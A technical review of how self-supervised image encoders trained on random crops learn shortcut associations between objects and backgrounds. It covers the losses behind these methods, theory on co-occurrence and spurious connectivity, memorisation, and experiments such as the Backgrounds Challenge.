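# Shortcut associations that self-supervised vision models learn from random crops, and how to detect them

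## How image encoders are trained on random crops and how they are scored

Self-supervised learning means training a model on unlabelled data by setting it a task made from the data itself, called a proxy task (or, in many papers, a pretext task). Researchers don't need the answers to this task, but they set it because a network that becomes good at it tends to learn features that are useful elsewhere. In computer vision, the result is an image encoder, or backbone, which is a network that turns a picture into a vector (a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers). Other programs then use the vector to classify the picture, find similar ones or estimate depth.

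Many encoders learn from the same proxy task. The training program cuts two random rectangles out of a photograph, changes their colours, and adjusts the network so that the two rectangles get similar vectors. Each altered rectangle is called a view. The task rests on the assumption that both views show the same thing, but one may contain a dog's head and the other only lawn. The program still adjusts the network to make their vectors similar, so the encoder can learn to associate lawn with dogs. This is a shortcut association, a link between parts of an image that helps with the proxy task but does not help identify the object, since a dog can also be on a sofa.

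### One training step of SimCLR

Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) presented SimCLR, a simple version of the idea, in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. They trained it without class labels, mostly on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

Each training step draws a batch of N images (4,096 by default) and makes two views of each, for a total of 2N views. Every view passes through the encoder, ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network with about 24 million parameters that outputs a vector of 2,048 numbers. A much smaller network, the projector, turns this into a vector of 128 numbers. "Embedding" can refer to either vector, so it matters which one a given result is about.

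The loss works on the projector's output z. It measures closeness by cosine similarity, written sim, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. For views i and j of the same image the loss is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over all other views in the batch. One is the partner j, and the other 2(N − 1), or 8,190 at the default batch size, come from other photographs and act as negative examples. The loss is low only when view i lies much closer to its partner than to the negatives. Training averages this loss over all pairs, in both directions, and adjusts the weights of the encoder and projector to reduce the average.

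The temperature τ controls how much more weight a closer view gets. Suppose the partner has similarity 0.9 and some negative has 0.5. At τ = 1 the partner gets about 1.5 times as much weight as the negative, and at τ = 0.1 about 55 times as much. Chen and colleagues tried several values, and their results show that a network can get better at the proxy task while its features get worse for telling objects apart. The network matched views correctly 90.5% of the time at τ = 0.05 and 87.8% at τ = 0.1, but a simple classifier on top of the encoder named the object correctly 59.7% of the time at τ = 0.05 and 64.4% at τ = 0.1.

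The same paper describes an early shortcut. Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, and a histogram of pixel intensities is enough to tell many photographs apart. Chen and colleagues conjectured that a network could match crops by tint alone, so they distorted the colours of each view at random. Raising the distortion from one-eighth strength to full strength increased the classifier's accuracy from 59.6% to 63.2%, while the same change slightly lowered the accuracy of a network trained with labels, from 77.0% to 75.7%. Distorting colours removes tint as a clue, but the lawn is still visible in the crops.

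### VICReg and the other losses

*A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) notes that SimCLR's architecture resembles those of VICReg and Barlow Twins, two methods from 2021. They differ mainly in how they prevent collapse. If the loss rewarded only similar outputs for the two views, an encoder could achieve a perfect result by outputting the same vector for every picture. SimCLR prevents this with negatives, while VICReg (Bardes, Ponce and LeCun) uses statistics of the batch instead.

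A VICReg step also starts with two views per image, an encoder and a projector. The paper calls the projector an expander, and its output has 8,192 numbers, compared with 2,048 for the encoder. This gives two batches, Z and Z′, each containing n embeddings with d coordinates. The loss has three terms.

The invariance term is the mean squared distance between the two embeddings of each image:

$$s(Z,Z') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert z_i - z'_i\rVert^2$$

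The variance term looks at one coordinate at a time, takes its standard deviation over the batch, and adds to the loss whatever that deviation lacks to reach 1:

$$v(Z) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} \max\left(0,\; 1 - \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(z^j)+\epsilon}\right)$$

Here ε is a tiny constant for numerical stability. A network that gives every image the same vector has zero variance, so it receives the maximum penalty.

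The covariance term sums the squared off-diagonal entries of the batch's covariance matrix C(Z):

$$c(Z) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i\neq j} [C(Z)]_{i,j}^2$$

It is zero when no two coordinates rise and fall together. Without it, thousands of coordinates could all carry the same piece of information. The whole loss is

$$\ell = 25\, s(Z,Z') + 25\,[v(Z)+v(Z')] + 1\,[c(Z)+c(Z')]$$

When Bardes and colleagues removed the variance term, all embeddings collapsed to a single vector. When they kept the invariance and variance terms but removed the covariance term, a run of 100 epochs (passes through the data) still reached 57.5% on ImageNet. *Radial-VCReg* (2026) builds on the same three terms.

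Barlow Twins computes the correlations between the coordinates of Z and those of Z′, and trains the encoder so that each coordinate correlates fully with its counterpart and with no other. BYOL also uses no negatives. It trains one network, through an extra predictor layer, to match the output of a second network whose weights are a slow running average of the first's. DINO (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021, *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*) keeps this pair of networks, called the student and teacher, but drops the predictor and turns both outputs into probability distributions. It avoids collapse by centring the teacher's output, which means subtracting a running mean, and sharpening it with a low temperature.

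None of these losses has a term that depends on which part of the photograph a crop came from, so a pair of crops that both show a swan counts the same as a pair where one shows the swan and the other shows water.

After training, researchers usually discard the projector and keep the encoder, because the encoder's output has worked better for classification. In SimCLR it beat the projector's output by more than 10 percentage points. Chen and colleagues also trained small networks to predict from each output how the program had altered the image. These networks identified which of four rotations it had applied in 67.6% of cases from the encoder's output and 25.6% from the projector's, where guessing gives 25%. The projector removes much of what differs between two views, because the loss penalizes those differences, while the encoder retains more of it. A shortcut association may therefore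 be stronger in one output than in the other.

### The random crop

Chen and colleagues took their cropping procedure from earlier work with labelled images, and later methods copied it. The program draws an area uniformly between 8% and 100% of the picture and an aspect ratio between 3/4 and 4/3. It places a rectangle of that size and shape at a random location in the picture, as *VICRegL* (2022), a successor to VICReg, also describes. Then it resizes the rectangle to 224 × 224 pixels and mirrors it half of the time. The program makes all of these random choices again for the second view. Bardes and colleagues use the same range of areas, although a line of code in their appendix has 0.1 as the upper limit, which contradicts their text and looks like a typing error.

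At the lower limit of 8% of the area, a square crop from a square picture has sides 28% as long as the picture's. If crop areas are drawn uniformly, each crop covers less than half of the picture in about one pair out of five. Chen and colleagues point out that random cropping alone produces both pairs in which a large view contains a small one and pairs of neighbouring views. In a neighbouring pair, one crop can contain the bird and the other only its surroundings.

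DINO-type training adds smaller crops. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (Scardecchia, 2025), a review, traces this scheme, called multi-crop, to SwAV, an earlier clustering method. DINO takes two global crops of 224 × 224 pixels, which typically cover more than half of the picture, and several local crops of 96 × 96 pixels, which cover less. The student network receives all the crops and the teacher receives only the global ones, so the student has to match the teacher's output for a large crop using only a small one. *Two Global Crops Suffice* (Sunagad, Jesslen and Kortylewski, 2026) gives the usual settings as two global crops of 32% to 100% of the area and eight local crops of 5% to 32%. That makes 18 comparisons per photograph, and the student sees a local crop in 16 of them. A crop with 5% of the area can easily miss the object.

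Current encoders still train this way, at least in the DINO family. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, trained a network of 6.7 billion parameters, largely on a curated set of about 1.7 billion web images, with two global crops of 256 × 256 pixels and eight local crops of 112 × 112 pixels per image. They kept the original DINO loss between crops, but a second loss term of equal weight also trains the student to reproduce the teacher's features for patches hidden in the student's global crops.

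In September 2026, Sunagad and colleagues tested whether random cropping is still necessary by retraining DINO-type models on ImageNet for 100 epochs. With two global crops and no local ones, a nearest-neighbour classifier reached 72.4% accuracy. When all views showed the same rectangle and differed only in colour and similar effects, accuracy fell to 22.4%. At that scale, most of the accuracy depends on the shift in position between views, which also lets object and background fall into different crops. They did not analyse DINOv3, which is trained at a far larger scale, and they leave open how the relative importance of the position shift changes with scale. The results also do not automatically apply to encoders trained on another proxy task, such as masked autoencoders, which fill in hidden parts of a picture.

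### How researchers score an encoder

Researchers usually score an encoder with a linear probe. They freeze the encoder, compute an embedding for every labelled training image, and train a single linear layer to predict the class from the embedding. The score is the share of held-out images for which the layer ranks the correct class highest. A linear layer can do little more than compute weighted sums of the embedding's values, so a high score means that the embedding already contains the class in a form that is easy to extract.

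Caron and colleagues found that linear scores moved a good deal with the learning rate, and they reported a second measure beside them, the nearest-neighbour (k-NN) classifier. It involves no training. The program stores the embeddings of all labelled training images, finds the k stored embeddings most similar to that of a new image, and lets their labels vote, with closer neighbours counting for more. They found k = 20 the most reliable choice. Their comparison on ImageNet includes these scores:

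| Method | Encoder | Linear probe (%) | k-NN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | ResNet-50 | 69.1 | 60.7 |
| Barlow Twins | ResNet-50 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| BYOL | ResNet-50 | 74.4 | 64.8 |
| DINO | ResNet-50 | 75.3 | 67.5 |
| DINO | small vision transformer | 77.0 | 74.5 |
| Training with labels | ResNet-50 | 79.3 | 79.3 |

VICReg's linear score with the same ResNet-50 is 73.2%. The two measures can rank models differently, as BYOL is ahead of Barlow Twins on one and behind on the other. Scores have since risen a lot. Siméoni and colleagues compared datasets using a shortened training run, in which a model trained on their chosen mixture scored 87.2% with a linear probe and 84.6% with nearest neighbours.

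Both measures normally use a central crop of the picture, which usually includes the object. A correct answer shows that the embedding contains information about the class, but not whether that information came from the bird or the water.

Researchers also look at the train-test gap, which is a classifier's accuracy on images from the training set minus its accuracy on held-out images. A wide gap is usually a sign of overfitting, meaning that the model has fitted peculiarities of its training images that don't recur elsewhere. But the gap can fail to reveal an encoder's memory of individual images. Meehan, Bordes and colleagues (2023) found in *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?* that such memory can grow without showing up in linear probing results.

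### Two kinds of association

Meehan and colleagues' main example is a photograph of a black swan on water. They took a crop containing only water, computed its embedding with an encoder trained on the photograph, and found other pictures with similar embeddings. From these they could reconstruct a black swan. Then they did the same with a water crop from a photograph outside the training set. This time the reconstruction showed some kind of waterbird, but not the one in the photograph.

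An encoder can learn to associate water with waterbirds through a dataset-level correlation or through memorisation. The correlation arises because many training photographs with water in them also contain ducks, pelicans or other water animals, so an encoder that has processed enough of them learns the association without relying on any particular photograph. In memorisation, which Meehan and colleagues call déjà vu memorisation, the encoder associates a specific patch of water with a specific swan because it trained on crops of the photograph that contains both.

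A precise answer does not prove memorisation by itself. If black swans were the only water animals in the dataset, any encoder trained on it could infer a black swan from water by correlation alone. The formal definition therefore depends on whether another encoder, trained on similar pictures but without this one, would make the same link.

The two kinds of association also do different harm. A correlation can mislead an encoder on new pictures, as when a land bird stands in front of a lake. Memorisation can expose information about the people and things in the training set. Meehan and colleagues give the example of private photographs, where an encoder might tie a person's face to the place in the background, and someone with part of the photograph could recover the rest. One crop of water can carry both kinds of association, so counting how often the background predicts the object does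 not separate them.

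## Why matching crops ties an object to its surroundings

*Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (Purushwalkam and Gupta, 2020) illustrates the problem with a photograph of a room. Four crops of it show a couch, a dining table, a refrigerator and a window. An encoder that gives all four crops similar vectors does well at the proxy task but gets worse at telling a couch from a refrigerator. Yet encoders trained this way still classify pictures well.

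Purushwalkam and Gupta offered two hypotheses for why matching crops works despite this problem. The first is that ImageNet photographs mostly show a single object near the centre, so two crops tend to contain parts of the same thing, and matching a dog's ear with its paw is useful. The second is that the networks of 2020 were too weak to fully optimize the faulty objective and reached a compromise that happens to work. They tested only the first, by training on the cluttered scenes of the COCO dataset, and the results supported it.

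Standard test sets can hide the problem too. If couches and televisions appear together in most test pictures, an encoder that can't distinguish them still gets most of the labels right.

Cropping also helps a network respond consistently to partly hidden objects, because a crop that cuts off half a dog resembles a photograph in which something stands in front of the dog. Purushwalkam and Gupta measured how steadily a network's ten most consistent units responded to an object as other things covered more or less of it. MoCo v2, a contrastive method similar to SimCLR, scored 84.2% of the possible maximum, against 80.9% for a network trained with labels. It did worse at responding similarly to different objects of the same category seen from the same angle, scoring 62.5% against 66.1%.

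### How often a crop misses the object

The chance that a random crop touches an object depends on where the object is. If a square picture has sides of length 1 and the crops are squares with sides of 0.5, the left edge of a crop falls anywhere between 0 and 0.5 with equal probability, and so does its top edge. A crop touches an object that fills the square of side 0.3 in the top left corner only if both edges fall between 0 and 0.3, which has probability (0.3/0.5)² = 0.36.

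The program draws the two crops independently, and each has a 36% chance of touching the object. Both touch it in 13% of pairs, and neither does in 41%. In the remaining 46% (2 × 0.36 × 0.64), exactly one crop touches it, and the network learns to match a view with the object to a view of its surroundings. These figures count a crop as touching the object even if it catches only a sliver. If slivers counted as misses, the 46% would shrink and more pairs would have no object.

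If the same object is at the centre, every crop of side 0.5 contains at least a quarter of it. Smaller crops can still miss it, and a crop with 5% of the image's area (sides of about 0.22) does so about 55% of the time.

Real crops vary in size, and SimCLR's cover 8% to 100% of the image. If the crops are square and their areas are uniformly distributed over that range, about 36% of pairs include the corner object in only one crop, while fewer than 1% of crops miss the centred object. DINO's local crops cover 5% to 32% of the image, and about 8% of them would miss the centred object. Multi-crop therefore brings back some of the problem even in ImageNet, where objects tend to be centred.

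### What the loss measures

Pairs like these would do little harm if they cancelled out over a large dataset, but dogs appear on lawns more often than chance would have it. Chen, Bardes and colleagues (2022), in *Bag of Image Patch Embedding Behind the Success of Self-Supervised Learning*, proved that one contrastive loss measures exactly this excess. The spectral contrastive loss is

$$L_S = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{same}}\left[z_1^\top z_2\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{any}}\left[(z_1^\top z_2)^2\right]$$

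The first average runs over pairs of patches from the same photograph, and the second over pairs drawn independently from the whole dataset. Minimising this loss is equivalent to minimising

$$L_C = \mathbb{E}_{\text{any}}\left[\left(w\, z_1^\top z_2 - \frac{p(x_1,x_2)}{p(x_1)\,p(x_2)}\right)^2\right], \qquad w = 2\lambda$$

Multiplying out the square shows why. The cross term gives the first part of the spectral loss, the squared dot product gives the second, and the squared fraction doesn't depend on the network.

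The fraction compares how often two patches appear in the same photograph with how often they would appear together if drawn independently. Suppose dog patches make up 2% of all patches and lawn patches 5%. Two independent draws would give a dog and then a lawn 0.1% of the time. If two draws from the same photograph give that pair 0.4% of the time, the fraction is 4, and the loss is lowest when the dot product of the two embeddings is correspondingly large.

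Matching crops trains the encoder to associate patches that occur together, whether or not they belong to the same object. A dog's ear and paw occur together, and so do a dog and a lawn. Because the encoder learns both associations in the same way, the shortcut is hard to remove without losing much of what it learns.

Chen, Bardes and colleagues showed how much a model can learn from co-occurrence alone by training only on small patches of fixed size. They trained SimCLR on 14 × 14 pixel patches of the 32 × 32 pixel pictures in CIFAR-10, then averaged the embeddings of 256 patches for each picture. A linear probe reached 90.8% accuracy, compared with 90.2% for ordinary training and testing. On ImageNet, patches of 32 × 32 pixels gave 62%. The proof covers only the spectral loss. Its extension to SimCLR or VICReg relies on earlier work on the similarity of these methods, so the result is approximate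 for them.

How common a class is also affects which links form. In *An Investigation of Representation and Allocation Harms in Contrastive Learning*, Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2023) trained SimCLR on CIFAR-10 with only 1% of the automobile pictures. The average distance between automobiles and trucks shrank to 0.78 of its value under balanced training. Airplanes and ships also moved closer together when either was scarce, to 0.89 and 0.94 of the balanced distance. Maity and colleagues point to the blue backgrounds these two classes share, but they didn't separate background from shape, so this is a plausible but undemonstrated cause. In a simulation with three groups, only two of them linked, cutting one of the linked groups to a sixteenth of its size raised the cosine similarity between the two from 0.52 to 0.83.

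If small crops miss objects, larger crops might seem the obvious answer. Cui, Wen and Wang (2025), in *An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, showed that this has a cost. Their upper limit on the error of a simple classifier has the form

$$R_{\text{sup}} \le \frac{1}{1-\tau}\left[R_{\text{un}} - \text{correction} + D_{\text{class}} + D_{\text{image}}\right]$$

Here R_un is the contrastive loss, τ is the probability that at least one negative has the same class as the image, and the correction accounts for such negatives. D_class is the distance from a view of one photograph to the nearest view of another photograph of the same class. D_image is the distance between the two most different views of one photograph. Smaller crops reduce D_class because a crop of one car's wheel looks much like a crop of any other car's wheel. They also increase D_image because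 one crop can show only the wheel and the other only the road.

Cui and colleagues trained SimCLR on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, two sets of small pictures. The crop range with the lowest sum of the two distances also gave the best linear probe result. The formula is a guide to the direction of an effect more than to its size, because the factor in front of the bracket is about 60 with 4,095 other photographs in a batch and 1,000 equally common classes.

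### Spurious connectivity

Co-occurrence explains why a model links a background to an object, but not why a classifier would rely more on the background than on the object. *Views Can Be Deceiving* (Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes an explanation for this reliance and tests it on datasets with a known misleading attribute.

The standard example is Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and waterbirds on land and water backgrounds. Most of its training pictures show a bird in its usual habitat. Bird type and background define four groups, and worst-group accuracy is a classifier's accuracy on the group where it does worst. A classifier that uses only the background could have high average accuracy on pictures like the training set, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero because it would misclassify every waterbird on land.

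Hamidieh and colleagues treat all possible views as points in a network. The strength of the link between two views is the probability that the training program produces both from one photograph. Spurious connectivity is the average link strength between groups of views with the same background but different types of bird. Invariant connectivity is the average between groups with the same type of bird but different backgrounds. Opposite connectivity is the average between groups that share neither.

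A pair of views from one photograph can connect two groups because cropping and recolouring change what a view appears to show. A crop that cuts out the duck but keeps the lake could just as well come from a picture of a sparrow by a lake. Connecting ducks on water to ducks on land requires a view that keeps the duck but makes its background look like land. The central assumption is that augmentations (the random changes that produce the views) erase the class more often than the background.

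To check this, Hamidieh and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell two groups apart, using features from CLIP, an encoder trained on pictures with captions. They then tested it on heavily augmented pictures and used its error rate as a proxy for how connected the groups were. On Waterbirds, the error was 25.3% for groups with the same background, 11.2% for groups with the same type of bird and 7.8% for groups that shared neither. On the other three datasets they measured, groups that shared only the spurious feature were also more connected than groups that shared only the class. The augmentations combined cropping with colour changes, so the results don't show how much of the effect comes from cropping alone.

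The theorem concerns a simplified network with four groups of equal size. Let r be the strength of a link between views that share both bird and background, s between views that share only the background, c between views that share only the bird, and o between views that share neither. The theorem assumes that r is larger than s and c, and that both are larger than o. The spectral contrastive loss then places the groups along two axes, apart from a component that all groups have in common. Up to a common scale, their positions are

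$$\text{background axis: } \pm\sqrt{r+s-c-o} \qquad \text{class axis: } \pm\sqrt{r-s+c-o}$$

Both features remain, but background separates the groups more than class does whenever s is larger than c. With r = 10, s = 4, c = 2 and o = 1, the squared positions are 11 for background and 7 for class.

The effect on a linear probe depends on its training pictures. If they include only waterbirds on water and land birds on land, the classifier with the widest margin weights both axes in proportion to their spread. For a waterbird on land, the class axis contributes +7 and the background axis −11, so the bird is misclassified as a land bird. In general the sum is 2(c − s), so this error occurs exactly when spurious connectivity (s) exceeds invariant connectivity (c). If the training pictures include all four groups, the probe can use the class axis alone and make no mistakes. In the paper's corollary,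 the background margin is the smaller of the two, which conflicts with the paper's conclusion that the classifier relies on the background. The eigenvalues in the proof support the conclusion, so this account follows them.

So the simple model predicts no failure for a probe trained on balanced groups, but Hamidieh and colleagues found failures even with balanced groups. Noise or limited capacity in a real encoder could obscure a weakly represented class, and the theorem accounts for neither. The theorem also assumes a contrastive loss, while most of their experiments used SimSiam, which, like BYOL, uses no negatives.

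Their main results are below. LateTVG is their remedy, and its column gives the mean over the five best settings. The connectivity columns are error rates and the last three columns are worst-group accuracies, both in percent.

| Dataset | Class / misleading attribute | Spurious connectivity | Invariant connectivity | SimSiam | LateTVG | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | hair colour / gender | 10.4 | 3.7 | 77.5 | 81.8 | 81.7 |
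| Coloured MNIST | digit / colour | 31.6 | 8.3 | 80.7 | 77.2 | 94.9 |
| MetaShift | cat or dog / indoors or outdoors | 16.3 | 13.6 | 42.3 | 60.3 | 83.5 |
| Spurious CIFAR-10 | object / colour of added lines | not measured | not measured | 43.4 | 54.6 | 79.6 |
| Waterbirds | bird type / background | 25.3 | 11.2 | 48.3 | 51.9 | 41.1 |

Connectivity doesn't predict worst-group accuracy. Coloured MNIST has the largest gap between the two connectivities but the highest worst-group accuracy with SimSiam, while MetaShift has the smallest gap and the lowest accuracy. The Waterbirds figure is also weak evidence for reliance on backgrounds, because the encoder had hardly learned to recognise birds. Its average accuracy was only 50.7%, about what guessing between two classes would give. Encoders first trained on ImageNet did far better on Waterbirds, with a worst-group accuracy of 79.3% for SimSiam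 and 78.8% for SimCLR, compared with 84.3% for ImageNet training with labels.

One countermeasure is to balance the groups before self-supervised training, which Hamidieh and colleagues did by repeating pictures from the small groups until all groups were the same size. Worst-group accuracy rose by 4.1 points on CelebA and 2.7 on MetaShift, barely changed on Waterbirds, and fell by 5.3 on Coloured MNIST and 19.4 on Spurious CIFAR-10. These results fit the idea that the links come from augmenting single pictures, whatever the group sizes. But repeating a few pictures many times reduces the variety of the training set, which could explain the losses equally well.

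LateTVG changes the encoder instead of the pictures. One view passes through the normal encoder, and the other through a copy with the smallest weights in the last few layers set to zero. Training then makes the two outputs similar, as usual. Hamidieh and colleagues expect the late layers to encode easily learned attributes, so an encoder trained to produce similar outputs without some of those layers' weights should rely on these attributes less. The self-supervised stage needs no class or group labels, but choosing the best setting by worst-group accuracy does.

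The remedy helped on four of the five datasets. The paper's headline figures are higher than those in the table, such as 79.6% on MetaShift for the best setting. But on three datasets, the headline worst-group accuracy exceeds the average accuracy listed for the same method, which is impossible for a single model, so the means over five settings are safer to use. The remedy's effect on connectivity inside the encoder was also uneven. On Waterbirds, spurious connectivity fell only from 44.9% to 44.6%.

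A further experiment used pictures closer to photographs of everyday objects. They came from Hard ImageNet, a set of 15 ImageNet classes whose surroundings give strong hints about the object. A SimSiam encoder with a balanced linear probe classified 79.5% of intact pictures correctly, and 53.5% when grey covered the whole box around the object. Guessing would give about 7%. LateTVG at its mildest setting lowered the figures to 78.0% and 51.1%, and at its strongest to 68.4% and 42.4%. The strongest setting lowered accuracy by 11.1 points on both intact and covered pictures, so the encoder lost information about the object as well as the background.

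### A low loss does not settle which features survive

*Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (Robinson, Sun and colleagues, 2021) proves that an encoder can master the proxy task without using everything in the picture, so longer training or a better optimiser won't necessarily fix this. In the paper's terms, a feature is suppressed if its value makes no difference to the distribution of embeddings, and distinguished if different values always lead to separate regions of the embedding space.

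With infinitely many negatives, SimCLR's type of loss becomes, up to a constant,

$$L = \frac{1}{2\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x)-f(x^+)\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\log \mathbb{E}\, e^{f(x^+)^\top f(x^-)/\tau}$$

The first part of the loss is small when two views of the same picture have close embeddings, and the second is small when the embeddings of different pictures spread evenly over a sphere. Suppose each picture has a colour and a shape, both already uniform over a sphere. An encoder that outputs only the colour gives both views the same embedding and spreads different pictures evenly, so it reaches the minimum while ignoring shape. Another encoder can keep shape and reach the same minimum.

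The proof assumes that the features are independent, but water and waterbirds are correlated. It also assumes that each feature is a property of the whole picture that both views share, which fails when a random crop removes the bird from one view. The theorem therefore shows only that the loss allows an encoder to drop the object. It doesn't explain why an encoder would prefer the background, though the imbalance that Hamidieh and colleagues measured might.

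Robinson and colleagues also tested the idea on artificial pictures. They pasted copies of a handwritten digit over photographs of objects and trained seven SimCLR encoders with different settings. Encoders with a lower loss recognised the digit better and the object worse. In a test with 33 encoders and pictures that varied in colour, shape and texture, encoders with a lower loss recognised colour better but shape and texture worse. Lowering the temperature improved recognition of shape and texture but worsened recognition of colour.

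Robinson and colleagues also show that if an image, its partner and all its negatives share a feature, an encoder that minimises the loss suppresses that feature, because it is useless for telling them apart. This suggests that negatives with the same background as the image would discourage the encoder from using the background. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) instead varies the background within each pair, using an image generator to put one object on several backgrounds and training on pairs of the resulting images. Robinson and colleagues' method needs no new images. During training, it makes each partner slightly less similar to the image and each negative slightly more similar, so that the features already in use are no longer enough. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, this raised MoCo v2's accuracy from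 80.4% to 81.1%.

### Shortcuts in other proxy tasks

An earlier proxy task had the same kind of flaw as random crops. In *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015) trained a network to predict the relative position of two patches from one photograph. Camera lenses focus colours slightly differently, which leaves faint colour fringes that change with distance from the centre of the image. The network could use these fringes to work out where each patch came from without recognising anything in it. They altered the colour channels to remove this clue, and left gaps between patches so that the network couldn't match lines running across the border. Colour histograms caused a similar problem in SimCLR, and colour distortion was a similar fix. Fringes and tints are easy to remove because they have little to do with what a picture shows.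 The background is harder to remove because it is part of the picture's content, and any distortion strong enough to erase it will often erase the object too.

Masked prediction trains a model without matching crops. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) divided each picture into 196 patches, hid 75% of them, and trained an encoder and a decoder to fill in the rest. Associating ducks with water helps with this task too, so training still rewards the association, but less than crop matching does, for two reasons.

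An object with sides 0.3 times as long as the picture's covers about 16 patches, and random masking hides all 16 less than 1% of the time. The network can therefore usually predict the hidden parts of a duck from the visible ones. Methods that hide large connected blocks lose some of this advantage, since one block can cover a whole object. The loss also has no term that makes the embedding of water similar to that of a duck. The encoder can represent the water as water, while the decoder, which researchers usually discard, predicts what is hidden. These arguments rest on the design of the task, and none of the theorems above covers masked prediction. DINOv3 uses both kinds of loss, so it keeps the incentive to match an object to its surroundings.

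### From many photographs to one

These results all describe averages over a large population of pictures. Connectivity is a property of groups, Robinson and colleagues assume infinitely many negatives, and the co-occurrence fraction uses the true frequencies of patches. The results explain the dataset-level correlation between water and waterbirds, but not déjà vu memorisation, because population frequencies would not tie a patch of water to one particular swan.

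On a finite training set, the co-occurrence formula favours memorisation. Suppose there are N photographs and every patch occurs in only one of them. The fraction is N for two patches from the same photograph and zero for two from different photographs. With ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs, the loss would be lowest if the model matched every patch to its own photograph and no other. It would then associate a patch of water with the swan in the same photograph, but not with the water in other photographs.

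No real encoder reaches that point, because an embedding of 2,048 numbers can't keep 1.3 million photographs exactly at right angles to each other, and a network gives similar patches similar outputs unless training forces them apart. A real encoder therefore falls between general association and individual memory, and the theory doesn't determine where, or which photographs it would memorize. If Purushwalkam and Gupta's untested hypothesis is right, and weak networks were part of the reason crop matching worked in 2020, larger networks trained for longer could follow the objective more closely and tie more objects to their own backgrounds. Meehan and colleagues measured this kind of memory directly by comparing two encoders, only one of which had trained on the photograph.

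## Training experiments that change the crops or the backgrounds

If matching crops makes an encoder rely on backgrounds, changing the crops or backgrounds used in training should change how much it relies on backgrounds. Several groups ran such experiments between 2020 and 2022, mostly with MoCo v2 or BYOL and with encoders no larger than a ResNet-50.

### The Backgrounds Challenge

Three of these groups used the same test, the Backgrounds Challenge, also called ImageNet-9. Xiao and colleagues built it from pictures in nine broad ImageNet classes, including birds, dogs and fish. They separated the objects from their backgrounds and recombined the parts. Ryali, Schwab and Morcos (2021), in *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations*, describe the versions that matter most here:

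- Original: the unaltered picture.
- Only-FG: the object on a black background.
- Only-BG-T: the background, with tiles of the same background covering the object.
- Mixed-Same: the object on the background of another picture of its own class.
- Mixed-Rand: the object on the background of a random picture.
- Mixed-Next: the object on a background from the next class in a fixed order, so that the background always suggests the same wrong answer.

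The main score is the background gap, the accuracy on Mixed-Same minus the accuracy on Mixed-Rand. If an encoder's classifier ignored backgrounds, the gap would be zero. Pasting an object onto a new background leaves traces that can lower accuracy by themselves, but both versions have these traces, so the subtraction removes most of their effect.

Ryali and colleagues trained an ordinary MoCo v2 encoder on ImageNet for 220 epochs. It scored 81.8% on Mixed-Same and 70.7% on Mixed-Rand, a gap of 11.1 points. A ResNet-50 trained with labels had a gap of 7.3 points, so a model can come to rely on backgrounds without being trained to match crops. BYOL's gap was smaller than the ResNet-50's after 300 epochs, at 6.6 points, but grew to 9.1 after 1,000. With longer training, SwAV's gap rose from 10.9 to 11.4 points and MoCo v2's fell to 10.0.

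The gap reflects both the encoder and the linear classifier on top of it. The classifier learns from ordinary labelled pictures, in which backgrounds help predict the class, so it can add its own reliance on backgrounds.

### Whole scenes or single objects

Purushwalkam and Gupta compared training on scenes with training on single objects, using three MoCo v2 encoders trained on about 118,000 pictures each. One set contained whole COCO scenes, another contained objects cut out of COCO along hand-drawn boxes, and the third was a random tenth of ImageNet. They tested the encoders on Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday scenes, using both whole pictures and single objects cut out of them. The Pascal scores are mean average precision, which is 100 when, for every class, the classifier ranks all the pictures that contain it above all those that don't.

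| Training pictures | Whole Pascal pictures | Objects cut out of Pascal | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole COCO scenes | 64.4 | 71.9 | 33.6 |
| Objects cut out of COCO | 59.6 | 75.3 | 34.2 |
| A tenth of ImageNet | 62.3 | 73.9 | 38.5 |

Training on whole scenes gave the best result on whole pictures and the worst on isolated objects. This fits the idea that the scene-trained encoder uses surroundings and neighbouring objects, which are missing when an object is isolated. But the cut-out objects contain far fewer pixels and less variety than the scenes, which could explain why the encoder trained on them did poorly on whole pictures. That encoder might also do well on cut-outs only because they resemble its training images. To check this, Purushwalkam and Gupta selected whole Pascal pictures that show either a chair or a table but not both. The encoder trained on cut-outs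 still scored higher, with 74.9 against 73.6. This 1.3-point lead is much smaller than its 3.4-point lead on isolated objects, so familiarity may explain part of the reversal.

The encoders trained on all of ImageNet show less sign of a problem. On whole Pascal images, MoCo v2 scored 83.3 and training with labels scored 87.5, but on isolated objects they scored 90.0 and 90.1. If matching crops on ImageNet had made MoCo v2 rely much more on context than training with labels does, removing the context should have widened the gap.

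Mo, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Object-aware Contrastive Learning for Debiased Scene Representation*, kept the COCO scenes but took both random crops from inside a box around a single object. They found the boxes without labels by applying their method, ContraCAM, to an encoder already trained on the same pictures. ContraCAM estimates which regions of a picture do most to distinguish it from other pictures, then covers those regions and repeats the search to find more objects and any parts of each object it missed.

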